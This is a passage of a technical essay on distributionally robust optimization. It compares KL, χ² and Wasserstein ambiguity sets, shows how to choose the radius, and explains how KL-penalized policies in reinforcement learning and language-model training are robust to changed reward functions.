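If the loss has a heavy enough tail, the adversary can raise the expected loss without limit in a KL ball of any positive radius. Suppose a loss exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. If the radius is 0.01 nats, the adversary can pick a high level x and raise the probability of exceeding it to 0.01/(3 log x). This shift stays within the ball because its KL divergence is at most the new probability times the logarithm of one over the old probability. With x at one million, the new probability is 0.00024 and the expected loss is at least 241. With x at one billion, the expected loss is at least 160,000, and it keeps growing without limit as x increases.

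Now suppose that the loss exceeds x with probability exp(−x). The logarithm of one over that probability is x, so the KL divergence needed per unit of probability moved beyond x grows in proportion to the loss. The adversary can therefore raise the probability of exceeding x to only 0.01/x, which adds about 0.01 to the expected loss at every level x.

Hu and Hong prove the general result that the worst expected loss over a KL ball is finite exactly when the loss has a light right tail under P. For rewards, the condition applies to the left tail. A heavy right tail does no harm, since making large gains more likely would not lower the expected reward. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) assumes finite exponential moments of every order, a stronger condition that excludes even the exponential loss above.

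A different measure of distance may not help. Hu and Hong show that the same failure affects any measure bounded above by an increasing function of KL divergence, because a ball in that measure always contains a KL ball. Hellinger distance, total variation and the Prokhorov metric all have such a bound. Hu and Hong suggest capping the likelihood ratio as well, but leave the details to future work. For instance, if no outcome can become more than ten times as likely, the expected loss in the first example cannot exceed 15.

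A finite sample has a largest loss, so the dual formula applied to a sample always returns a finite number, even when the true worst case is infinite. In that case, the number depends heavily on the few largest losses in the sample and tends to grow as more data arrive.

### Reversing the arguments

The ball could instead consist of every Q for which KL(P‖Q) is at most ε. Kuhn and colleagues call this the likelihood ambiguity set. Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes and P is the empirical distribution of m observations. The data are exp(−m KL(P‖Q)) times as likely under Q as under P, the distribution that fits them best. The set therefore contains every distribution that makes the data at least exp(−mε) times as likely as P does. With 100 observations and a radius of 0.03, this threshold is about 5%. The set also contains exactly the distributions that a G-test, a standard goodness-of-fit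 test, would not reject at some significance level.

Under this ordering, Q must keep every outcome that P allows, but it may add new ones. Scaling P down to 99% and putting the other 1% anywhere gives a divergence of −log 0.99, or 0.010 nats. A ball of that radius therefore includes distributions with a 1% chance of the flood, or of anything worse. Someone has to specify the lowest possible reward, because without a floor the worst case is minus infinity at every positive radius.

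To derive the worst case, measure rewards from that floor, so that the lowest possible reward is zero. Let L be the density of Q relative to P on the outcomes that P allows, and let s be any extra weight that the adversary places on the floor. It minimizes E_P[LR] subject to two constraints: E_P[−log L] ≤ ε, with multiplier ν, and E_P[L] + s = 1, with multiplier α. Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero gives R + α − ν/L = 0, so

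$$L=\frac{\nu}{\alpha+R}.$$

The divergence constraint then fixes ν at exp(E_P[log(α + R)] − ε). The expected reward comes to ν − α, and the worst case is

$$\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\Big\{e^{-\varepsilon}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\alpha+R)]\big)-\alpha\Big\}.$$

Van Parys and Zwart give this formula for nonnegative rewards. The adversary still favours bad outcomes, but it scales each outcome's probability in inverse proportion to α + R instead of exponentially. It puts extra weight on the floor only if the best α is zero, in which case the worst expected reward is exp(−ε) times the geometric mean of the reward.

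Suppose the flood, at −200, is the worst possible outcome for the machine. Measured from −200, the geometric mean is about 200.5. At a radius of 0.087, just enough to allow 70% bad days under this ordering, the worst case is 8.3% lower, at 183.8, or −16.2 on the original scale. The adversary has moved 8.3% of the probability to the flood, which has never occurred. If the floor were −2,000, the result would be about ten times worse.

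### Four balls around the same distribution

Two other measures are common in DRO. The Pearson χ² divergence is the expectation under P of (dQ/dP − 1)². The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total, over all ways of moving probability to turn P into Q, of each amount moved times the distance it moves. In the table, the distance between two outcomes is the difference in their rewards. The last column gives the lowest mean reward in a ball just large enough to allow 70% bad days, when no reward can be below −200.

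| Measure | Bad days rise to 70% | Fire rises to 1% | Flood appears at 1% | Worst mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.082 | 0.082 | infinite | −0.52 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.087 | 0.010 | 0.010 | −16.2 |
| Pearson χ² | 0.16 | 100 | infinite | 0.30 |
| 1-Wasserstein | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.30 |

All four balls allow the same shift in ordinary days, but their worst cases range from 0.30 to −16.2, almost entirely because they allow different shifts in the tail.

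The χ² divergence squares the likelihood ratio, so a 10,000-fold increase in an outcome's probability adds heavily to the divergence. With the divergence limited to 0.16, the adversary raises the fire's probability about 80-fold, to 8 in 100,000, and lowers the mean mostly by making bad days more frequent. A formula in Kuhn and colleagues implies that no Q in a χ² ball of radius ε can lower the mean by more than √(ε · variance). The worst case is therefore finite whenever the variance is, including for the loss with the 1/x³ tail. The flood, however, remains impossible, as it does under KL(Q‖P).

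A Wasserstein ball does include the flood once its radius reaches 2, and the radius required is proportional to the damage. It also covers a kind of change that neither KL ball can. If every result came out 0.05 lower than P predicts, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.05, while both KL divergences would be infinite because the old and new values never coincide. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast in machine learning, where a learner early in training may visit situations that the expert it imitates never visited. A KL divergence compares probabilities point by point and can be undefined there, but a transport distance still measures how far the learner's distribution is from the expert's.

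This flexibility requires someone to define distance. When distance is the difference in reward, as in the table, and no floor interferes, the ball lowers every decision's mean by exactly its radius, so it never changes which decision is best. The ball becomes useful when distance is measured between states of the world, such as temperatures or positions of a robot's arm. It then lowers a decision's mean by at most the radius times the steepest rate at which the reward changes with the state, so it favours decisions whose rewards are insensitive to small changes in the state.

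### One step or a whole trajectory

Many decisions unfold over several steps, and the radius can apply to each step or to all of them together. For independent draws, the density of the whole sequence is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence over n identical steps is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q^n\,\|\,P^n)=n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

A radius of 0.01 nats per step thus allows 1 nat over 100 steps. If each step's reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the adversary can lower the expected total reward by 14.1. With 0.01 nats for the whole trajectory, the adversary can lower it by only 1.4.

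A KL ball over whole trajectories allows shifts that per-step balls rule out, even when its radius is only the per-step radius times the number of steps, because the adversary can concentrate the divergence on a few steps. Suppose the outcome of a 100-step trajectory depends on a one-in-a-million accident at one step. With 0.01 nats per step, the adversary can raise the accident's probability to 0.16%. With 1 nat for the whole trajectory, it can leave the other 99 steps unchanged and raise that probability to 9.5%. It could also make the steps depend on one another, so that bad results occur together.

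*Distributionally Robust Parametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2020) addresses a similar problem in statistical modelling. It compares a single KL ball around the joint distribution of inputs and outputs with separate balls for the inputs and for the outputs given each input. The single ball can be a much larger set and give overly cautious estimates, partly because the joint divergence weights each conditional change by its input's probability. A 5-nat change affecting 1% of cases therefore adds only 0.05 nats. Separate balls prevent this, but with C conditional distributions the modeller must choose C + 1 radii.

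### Choosing the radius

Data can help set the radius when the only concern is a limited sample. With k possible outcomes and m independent observations, a textbook bound says that the divergence of the empirical distribution from the true one exceeds ε with probability at most (m + 1)^k exp(−mε). The proof counts the possible empirical distributions and is called the method of types. *A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems* (2021) uses a radius from this method to control systems that switch at random between modes. For 95% confidence with 1,000 observations, the textbook bound gives a radius of 0.024 for three outcomes and 0.69 for 100. The empirical distribution is the first argument of this divergence, so the guarantee holds for the ball defined by KL(P‖Q) and does not carry over to the exponential-tilting ball.

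A smaller radius is enough if the aim is only to avoid overestimating one mean. For rewards that cannot be negative, Van Parys and Zwart show that the worst case over the KL(P‖Q) ball exceeds the true mean with probability at most

$$\big(e\,m\varepsilon\log m+e^2\big)\,e^{-m\varepsilon},$$

provided that mε is above 1. With 1,000 observations and a radius of 0.008, this is about 5%. The bound holds for continuous distributions and infinite variances alike, although the ball may not contain the true distribution at all. They also show why a Wasserstein ball does worse with heavy-tailed rewards. Its worst case is never lower than the sample mean minus the radius, so a single freakishly good result can leave the estimate too high.

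Bayesian methods also require a radius. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (2024) limits the divergence of Q from the model, averaged over the posterior. If the model family contains the true distribution, a closed formula gives the smallest radius at which the ambiguity set includes it. But the formula depends on the true parameters, which the decision-maker must estimate from the same sample.

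All these rules deal with sampling error. A record of past changes is more relevant to outside distribution shift. If the share of bad days once rose from 50% to 70%, the machine's owner might set the radius at 0.082 to allow for a repeat. That radius also lets the fire's probability rise to 1% and still excludes the flood, though the record of good and bad days is no evidence for either limit.

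## The adversary's tilt and the agent's tilt

An adversary that shifts the world's distribution away from P, at a penalty of λ per nat, can lower the value of a decision to −λ log E_P[exp(−R/λ)]. An agent that shifts its own choices away from π0, at a penalty of β per nat, can raise the value of its options to β log E_π0[exp(r/β)]. Apart from the names of the symbols, the expressions differ only by two minus signs. But the adversary and the agent change different distributions, and they move the value in opposite directions, so the similarity does not imply that a KL-penalized agent is robust.

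### One curve for both values

For a random variable X, define

$$C(s)=\frac{1}{s}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sX}\big].$$

The agent's value is C(1/β), where X is the reward of an action drawn from π0. The adversary's value is C(−1/λ), where X is the reward of a fixed decision under an outcome drawn from P. As s approaches zero from either side, C(s) approaches the mean of X. Its slope follows from the shortcut for the divergence of a tilt:

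$$C'(s)=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,P)}{s^2},$$

where P_s is P tilted by sX. The slope is never negative, so the agent's value is at least the mean under π0, and the adversary's is at most the mean under P. For a fair coin with rewards 0 and 1 and a price of 0.91 per nat, the agent gets 0.631 and the adversary leaves 0.369. Both are 0.131 from the mean of 0.5, because the distribution is symmetric.

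| | Adversary | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Outcomes, from P to Q | Actions, from π0 to π |
| Direction of the tilt | Towards low rewards | Towards high rewards |
| Value when the price is very high | Mean under P | Mean under π0 |
| Value when the price is near zero | Lowest possible reward | Highest possible reward |

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) treats the whole curve as a single measure of a choice's value, whoever makes the choice. The parameter s is strongly negative for an opponent's move, near zero for a chance event, and strongly positive for the agent's own move or a friend's.

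The curve also explains why the signs differ, since variation in reward benefits whichever side can respond to it. When β and λ are large, the agent's value is roughly the mean plus Var(r)/(2β), where Var(r) is the variance of reward across actions under π0. The adversary's value is roughly the mean minus Var(R)/(2λ), where Var(R) is the variance across outcomes for one action. More variation across actions gives the agent more to choose from, and more variation across outcomes gives the adversary more to exploit.

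The adversary is itself a KL-penalized chooser, with reward −R and reference distribution P. The robust problem therefore penalizes the adversary, rather than the agent, for departing from a reference distribution. Raising λ weakens the adversary and makes the agent's decision less cautious, whereas raising β keeps the agent closer to its default behavior.

One cannot infer the sign of s from behavior alone. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* gives a formula for changing the rewards and the sign of s together without changing the tilted distribution or the value. In the coin example, the agent chooses outcome 1 with probability 3/4, and its value is 0.631. An adversary that tilts the fair coin towards low rewards, with the same penalty per unit of KL divergence, produces the same probability and value if outcome 0 has a reward of 1.262 and outcome 1 has a reward of 0.262. To tell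 an agent from an adversary, one needs to know what the rewards are and who controls the coin.

Using the pessimistic sign doesn't always mean distrusting the probabilities. In *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes*, Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019) write the log-moment formula as a minimum or a maximum, depending on the sign of one parameter, and focus on the sign that gives extra weight to large losses. They acknowledge a link to KL balls but say their method is not explicitly robust, since they trust their probabilities and use the formula to make an intractable calculation manageable.

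### Robust choice without a reference policy

Suppose that action a earns a reward R_a, which depends on the outcome, and that the adversary sees the action before shifting the outcomes. An agent who is concerned only about outside shift then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,W_a(\lambda),$$

where W_a(λ) is the value of R_a when the adversary pays λ per nat. The sum is linear in π, so the agent can do no better than to take the action with the highest W_a every time. The problem contains P, λ and the rewards, but no π0. Two agents who agree on all three will make the same choice even if they have had entirely different habits up to now. With a fixed radius, V_a(ε) replaces W_a(λ) and the conclusion is the same.

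Longer problems work the same way. In a Markov decision process, an agent observes a state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves at random to a new state. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, put a KL ball around the next-state distribution P_{x,a} for each state x and action a. Their algorithm estimates these distributions from samples and repeatedly updates a table of robust values,

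$$U(x,a)\leftarrow r(x,a)+\gamma\,\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P_{x,a}}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\varepsilon\Big\},$$

where V is the highest robust value available in the next state and γ discounts later rewards. After enough updates, the agent takes the action with the highest U in each state.

Wang and colleagues also prove that once the radius reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive transition probability, the problem becomes finding the best path when every transition goes as badly as it can. At that radius, an adversary can make the lowest reward certain. Even an agent this pessimistic does not use a reference policy.

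*Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that the agent does not need to randomize when each state and action has its own ambiguity set, as in this algorithm. But a KL-penalized agent always randomizes if π0 does, because tilting by finite rewards keeps every positive probability positive.

The difference between the adversary's tilt and the agent's tilt remains when a KL penalty replaces the KL ball. One version of the problem in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) penalizes the adversary at a fixed rate per nat. But the penalty applies to changes in the next-state distribution, and the agent still takes the action with the highest value.

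Robust agents sometimes randomize to hedge, in proportions that depend on the rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 if a fair coin lands heads, the other gives 1 if it lands tails, and λ is 0.91. An adversary who sees the action first can reduce the value of either one to 0.369. If the adversary has to shift the coin's odds before the agent draws its action, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 0.5 by choosing each action half the time. A KL-penalized agent with mean rewards has no reason to hedge, and because both actions have a mean of 0.5, it keeps the proportions in π0. If π0 puts 90% probability on the heads action, so does the agent, and the adversary can reduce its value to 0.415.

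Someone who wants a robust agent to also stay near π0 has to add that requirement separately. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) does this with an objective that has one term for the adversary's shift in the dynamics and another for the agent's divergence from a reference policy, each with its own weight.

It would still be useful if a penalty on the agent happened to protect it from shifts in its environment. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies bonuses for randomness, which for actions are equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform π0. A bonus for visiting a wide variety of states guarantees a lower bound on the worst-case reward when the dynamics change. With an added bonus for random actions, the guarantee covers the same set of changes, but the bound is looser. The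 paper also shows that no bonus of either type solves the robust problem in general.

All of this concerns changes in the world. The next section covers the separate case of an adversary who can change the reward function.

### Two penalties in one objective

Since an agent might have reason to limit both kinds of movement, some researchers have put both tilts in one model. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that is unsure how its environment works and has a belief μ over possible models. In the notation used here, and for a single step, its value is

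$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{W_a/\beta}\big],\qquad W_a=-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^{-\bar R_a/\lambda}\big],$$

where R̄_a is the average reward of action a under a given model. The adversary tilts the belief towards unfavourable models, and the agent then tilts π0 towards actions that still look good. (Within each model, chance outcomes enter only through their average, so this agent is cautious about not knowing the odds and indifferent to gambles with known odds.) Letting both weights fall to zero gives the fully robust planner, which takes the action whose worst model is least bad. The reference policy then drops out, provided that it gives every action some probability.

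Grau-Moya and colleagues demonstrate the separate effects of the two tilts in a grid world. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for falling into a hole and loses 0.01 for each ordinary step. Its reference policy chooses uniformly among the available moves. Some tiles push the agent in a random direction, with probabilities it does not know. A pessimistic agent took a route that avoided these tiles, while an optimistic one, whose belief tilts towards favourable models, went through them. The penalty on the agent's own movement affected how wide a corridor it used. With β at 0.33, it took the wide corridors, because its own random steps made the narrow ones dangerous. With β at 0.09, it was precise enough to take the shorter, narrow ones.

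So the penalty towards π0 changed how the agent dealt with danger, but the danger came from randomness that the penalty had introduced.

In a second experiment, the agent updated its beliefs over 300 steps. A stronger pull towards the uniform policy π0 made it explore more but could lower its long-run reward, because β was fixed and the pull remained after the agent had learned the environment. The effect of tilting the belief, by contrast, eventually disappears, because the data rule out every model but the correct one and a belief in a single model can't be tilted.

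Grau-Moya and colleagues attribute the agent's penalty to limited computation, an idea that *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* develops in detail. Suppose an agent searches by drawing options at random until one falls in a target set. The measure of search effort should vary continuously with the probability of hitting the target, increase as that probability falls, and add up when the agent narrows its options in stages. Only a multiple of the logarithm of the expected number of draws satisfies all three conditions, and this measure leads to the KL penalty.

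An agent can also reach the tilted policy by searching. It draws an action from π0 and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the coin example, it always accepts the better answer and accepts the worse one a third of the time, so it needs 1.5 draws on average and ends with the better answer three times out of four. Here π0 is what the agent would do without deliberating, and β reflects how burdensome deliberation is.

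Melo nests the tilts in the other order. For each state of the world, a decision-maker tilts a reference distribution towards actions with high payoffs, and an adversary then tilts the probabilities of the states towards those where even this response earns little. The two penalties again have separate weights. The decision-maker also optimizes the reference distribution, which under a KL penalty equals the overall frequency of each action. Someone who acts the same way in every state therefore incurs no penalty, whatever the action is. The agent's penalty thus applies to attention to the state, and only the adversary represents concern that the prior is wrong.

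### Effective rewards for an uncertain score

In language-model training, the outcome that the agent is unsure about can be the reward itself. Hahami and colleagues replace the single score for each response with a distribution p of possible scores, and ask what one number should stand in for it in the usual KL-penalized objective. They derive two candidates:

$$\tilde r_{\pm}=\pm\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\pm r/\beta}\big].$$

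The minus sign gives the pessimistic effective reward, where an adversary shifts the distribution of a response's score away from p and incurs a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence. The plus sign comes from treating choice as Bayesian inference. This approach shifts the scores so that the maximum possible score is zero, treats "this response is optimal" as an event with probability exp(r/β), averages over the uncertainty in r, and applies Bayes' rule with prior π0.

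Uncertainty then counts in a response's favour, which is odd for an agent that cannot influence whether its uncertain scores turn out well. Suppose the agent could choose the joint distribution of its response and the score, with a penalty of β per nat of divergence from the joint distribution given by π0 and p. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, its best policy would be the one given by the optimistic reward. That reward therefore treats the agent as if it could change the distribution of scores as well as its policy, with the same penalty rate for both.

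Expanding the logarithm separates the effects of the mean μ, the variance σ² and the higher moments:

$$\tilde r_{\pm}\approx\Big(\mu+\frac{1}{6\beta^{2}}\,\kappa_3\Big)\pm\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\sigma^{2}+\frac{1}{24\beta^{3}}\,\kappa_4\Big).$$

Here κ₃ is the third central moment and κ₄ is the fourth central moment minus 3σ⁴. The variance term changes sign between the two versions, but the κ₃ term does not, so occasional very low scores pull down even the optimistic reward. For a normal distribution, only the mean and variance terms remain, and the formula is exact.

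Hahami and colleagues use the pessimistic version to organize three rules for combining an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models that score the same response. Coste and colleagues introduced these rules in 2024 as practical remedies for reward hacking. Averaging the scores is the limit of a very large β, when the adversary can hardly reweight the models. Taking the lowest score is the limit as β approaches zero. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, and it matches the pessimistic version exactly if the scores are normally distributed and the multiple is 1/(2β).

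Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

| β | Pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.080 | −0.8 |

At β = 0.05, the variance rule gives the response a lower reward than any model in the ensemble did. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the ensemble could produce a reward that low. They still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, where estimates of the higher moments are poor. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models. In small samples, the exact formula gives a reward that is too high on average, which makes the agent less pessimistic than intended.

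The minimum also depends heavily on the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members make correlated errors. An adversary who can only reweight existing scores cannot correct an error that all the models share, just as the distributions in a KL ball around past data give no probability to a flood that never occurred.

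The analysis is theoretical, with no experiments to show whether the exact formula trains better models than the older rules. The shared β is also a simplification, and Hahami and colleagues allow that the adversary's weight could be any multiple of the agent's. With separate weights and normally distributed scores, the policy is

$$\pi(a)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\sigma_a^2/(2\lambda)}{\beta}\right).$$

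If the weights are equal, a developer who raises β to keep the model closer to π0 also weakens the adversary, which makes the model less averse to uncertain rewards.

### A sure reward and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a risky one that is normally distributed with mean 1.2 and variance 1. Let β and λ both be 1, and let π0 choose each action half the time.

With mean rewards, the risky action is better than the sure one by 0.2. Its odds are therefore exp(0.2), about 1.22, and the agent takes it with probability 0.55. The pessimistic reward for the risky action is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is 0.3 below the sure reward, so the probability falls to 0.43. The optimistic reward is 1.7, so the probability rises to 0.67. The reference policy and the penalty on leaving it are the same in all three cases.

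When the standard deviation of the risky reward rises from 1 to 10, the agent that uses mean rewards still takes the risk 55% of the time. The pessimistic reward falls to −48.8, so an agent that uses it almost never takes the risk. Any caution the KL penalty provides does not depend on how variable an action's reward is.

The caution depends instead on what π0 does. The next table adds a reference policy that takes the risky action 99% of the time. It also adds a robust agent that has no penalty for deviating from π0 and whose adversary responds to each action separately. Each entry is the probability of taking the risky action.

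| Agent | π0 takes the risk 50% of the time | π0 takes the risk 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rewards, KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.992 |
| Pessimistic rewards, KL penalty | 0.43 | 0.987 |
| Optimistic rewards, KL penalty | 0.67 | 0.995 |
| Pessimistic rewards, no KL penalty | 0 | 0 |

The robust agent always takes the sure reward, for every reference policy in the table. If the adversary had to commit before the agent drew its action, the robust agent would take the risk 20% of the time, again regardless of π0. With a reckless π0, however, the KL penalty keeps even the pessimistic agent reckless.

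The example also shows a drawback of tying the weights together. If β and λ both rise from 1 to 5 with a uniform π0, the pessimistic agent's probability of choosing the risky action rises from 0.43 to 0.505. The higher β pulls the agent towards π0, but the higher λ shrinks the deduction for variance from 0.5 to 0.1, so the agent now prefers the risky action. If only β rises to 5, the probability is 0.485, and the agent still prefers the sure reward.

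*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the two remedies for a similar reason. If the proxy reward is wrong, an agent that maximizes it within a smaller region around π0 is still maximizing the wrong thing. The paper calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage without correcting the reward. It also cites two projects from 2025 in which developers used no KL penalty when training language models to reason. One of these projects used rule-based rewards.

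## The KL penalty as protection against a changed reward function

The penalty for leaving π0 protects against an adversary who changes the rewards, because a policy's penalized value equals its lowest expected reward over a particular set of alternative reward functions. The penalty gives no general protection against an adversary who changes how the world responds to an action.

### Deriving the set of rewards

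Fix a policy π, and let Δ(a) be an amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of action a. The converse Donsker–Varadhan formula, applied to π and π0 with f = Δ/β and multiplied by β, gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sup_{\Delta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\Big\}.$$

Subtracting both sides from E_π[r] and writing r′ for the changed reward r − Δ turns this into

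$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\inf_{r'}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r']+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{(r-r')/\beta}\big]\Big\}.$$

Adding a constant to r′ raises the first term in the bracket and lowers the second by the same amount, so the adversary loses nothing by choosing the constant that makes the second term zero. Reward functions with a negative second term don't help it either, because their expected reward is higher than the bracket. Hence

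$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\inf\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r']:\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{(r-r')/\beta}\big]\le 1\Big\}.$$

The set on the right, often called the robust set, includes r itself and depends on r, π0 and β but not on π. KL-penalized choice is therefore robust in the strict sense, since it picks the policy with the best worst case over a fixed set of rewards.

The converse formula holds with equality at f = log(π/π0), so the worst change is

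$$\Delta(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The adversary lowers the reward of every action that π takes more often than π0 does, and raises the reward of every action that π takes less often. (If π drops an action altogether, the formula calls for an infinite increase, which the adversary can approach but not reach.)

For the best policy, log(π/π0) is (r − V)/β, where V = β log E_π0[exp(r/β)] is the maximum value of the KL-penalized objective. The adversary's worst change therefore subtracts r − V from r, which leaves every action with the same reward, V.

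### Two actions with rewards 1.1 and 0.8

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) draws the robust set for a choice between two actions with rewards 1.1 and 0.8. With a uniform π0 and β = 1, the tilt gives the first action probability 0.574 and the second 0.426. The adversary lowers the first reward by 0.139 and raises the second by 0.161, which makes both about 0.961.

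| Probability of the first action | Expected reward under r | KL divergence from π0 | Worst expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 0.574 | 0.972 | 0.011 | 0.961 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 0.693 | 0.407 |

If both rewards are 0.961, every policy earns 0.961, but the agent's mixture still matters because the adversary responds to it. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary can cut that action's reward by log 2, or 0.693. At the best mixture, the adversary can't gain by changing the rewards further. To lower the first reward slightly more, it would have to raise the second by 1.35 times as much. The agent is 1.35 times as likely to take the first action as the second, so the two changes cancel in its expected reward. This is the indifference condition of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

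The constraint means the adversary has to raise one reward to lower the other. Lowering both by 0.1 would make the exponential average exp(0.1), or about 1.105, which is over the limit of 1. More generally, the exponential is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the adversary can shift reward among the actions but can't make the average of r′ under π0 lower than that of r.

That restriction matters less than it seems to, because changing the limit from 1 to exp(ε/β) lowers every policy's worst case by exactly ε and so leaves the best policy the same. With ε = 0.161 in the example, the worst-case rewards are both 0.8, and the adversary has not raised either action's reward. The agent is therefore guarding against the possibility that the first action's lead of 0.3 is spurious.

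The value of β determines how much the adversary can do:

| β | Probability of the first action | Change to the first reward | Change to the second reward | Both rewards afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.507 | −0.149 | +0.151 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.574 | −0.139 | +0.161 | 0.961 |
| 0.1 | 0.953 | −0.064 | +0.236 | 1.036 |

When β is very large, the constraint approximately requires that the average reward under π0 not fall, and the adversary can lower one reward by raising the other at a nearly constant rate. As β approaches zero, the adversary can no longer lower any reward, and the agent takes the better action. The set of reward functions available to the adversary grows with β, so training with a larger β protects the policy against more reward functions but lowers the guaranteed reward.

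### What the guarantee leaves out

Brekelmans and colleagues call this a form of "zero-shot" generalization. If the reward changes to any r′ in the set, the policy achieves at least its old penalized value without further training. For the two actions, that value is 0.961.

However, the trained policy can meet its guarantee and still do worse than π0. Suppose the rewards turn out to be 0.9 and 1.06, which the constraint allows. The trained policy then earns 0.968, just above its guarantee, while π0 earns 0.98. Training lowered the agent's reward because the score was higher for the action that turned out to be worse. A developer who uses the penalty to avoid harm relative to the reference model would need a bound on the difference between the two policies' rewards, but the duality bounds only the trained policy's reward.

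### Single decisions and longer problems

In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee made the argument for the case of a single decision. They started from the view that the KL penalty reflects limited computation and identified the indifference condition.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the idea to Markov decision processes and to a much wider class of objectives. Their theorem covers any concave objective over the frequencies with which the agent visits states and takes actions (with a mild continuity condition), including imitation learning, where there may be no reward at all. The adversary picks a reward function that makes even the best policy's return low, and pays a price for moving away from the original. For a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, the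 price is

$$\beta\,\max_s\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[e^{(r(s,a)-r'(s,a))/\beta}\big]-1\Big).$$

With β = 1, lowering every reward by 0.5 gains the adversary 0.5 but incurs a penalty of exp(0.5) − 1, or 0.649. The adversary never benefits from lowering every reward by the same amount. Husain and colleagues say that the adversary "pays a big price" for straying far from the original reward. This is true of large cuts, but for large increases the penalty is negative, and never below −β.

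They also prove that the policy which maximizes the penalized objective is an optimal policy, in the ordinary unpenalized sense, for the worst reward function. They call this "particularly striking", because it connects a penalized objective back to plain reward maximization. But it is weaker than it sounds. For penalties of this kind, they show that the worst reward has the form

$$r'(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\,|\,s,a\big],$$

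where V is a value for each state, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Summing these rewards along a path, with discounting, makes every term cancel except V at the starting state. Every policy therefore earns the same amount, and every policy is optimal. The two-action example has the same feature. The worst reward does not single out the agent's policy. That policy is special only because no other reward function in the game would hurt it more.

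Brekelmans and colleagues combined these results and derived the robust set explicitly. In a problem with several steps, the exponential constraint applies in each state separately, so the adversary can't offset a cut in one state with an increase in another. They illustrated this in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a reward pill, loses 1 for stepping into water and gets nothing otherwise. They trained policies with three penalty strengths and computed the worst-case change to the reward for each move.

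In the state just to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right, towards the pill, and raises the rewards for moving up or down, towards the water. The policy with the strongest penalty can withstand the largest cuts, but it also has the lowest penalized value. With the weakest penalty, the policy is nearly deterministic and the adversary can change the rewards only a little. Brekelmans and colleagues confirmed that each policy was optimal for its own penalized objective and that the adversary's changes left the agent indifferent between moves. The colours on the grid illustrate the theorem by showing computed changes to the rewards; the agent was not run in a grid with different rewards.

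### A disagreement over entropy

An entropy bonus gives the same policy as a KL penalty towards a uniform π0, but a different robust set. With n actions, the entropy of π is log n minus KL(π‖π0), so the two objectives differ by the constant β log n.

Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine analysed the entropy version in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). By the account of Brekelmans and colleagues, their constraint has a plain sum over actions where the KL version has an average under π0:

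$$\sum_a e^{(r(a)-r'(a))/\beta}\le 1.$$

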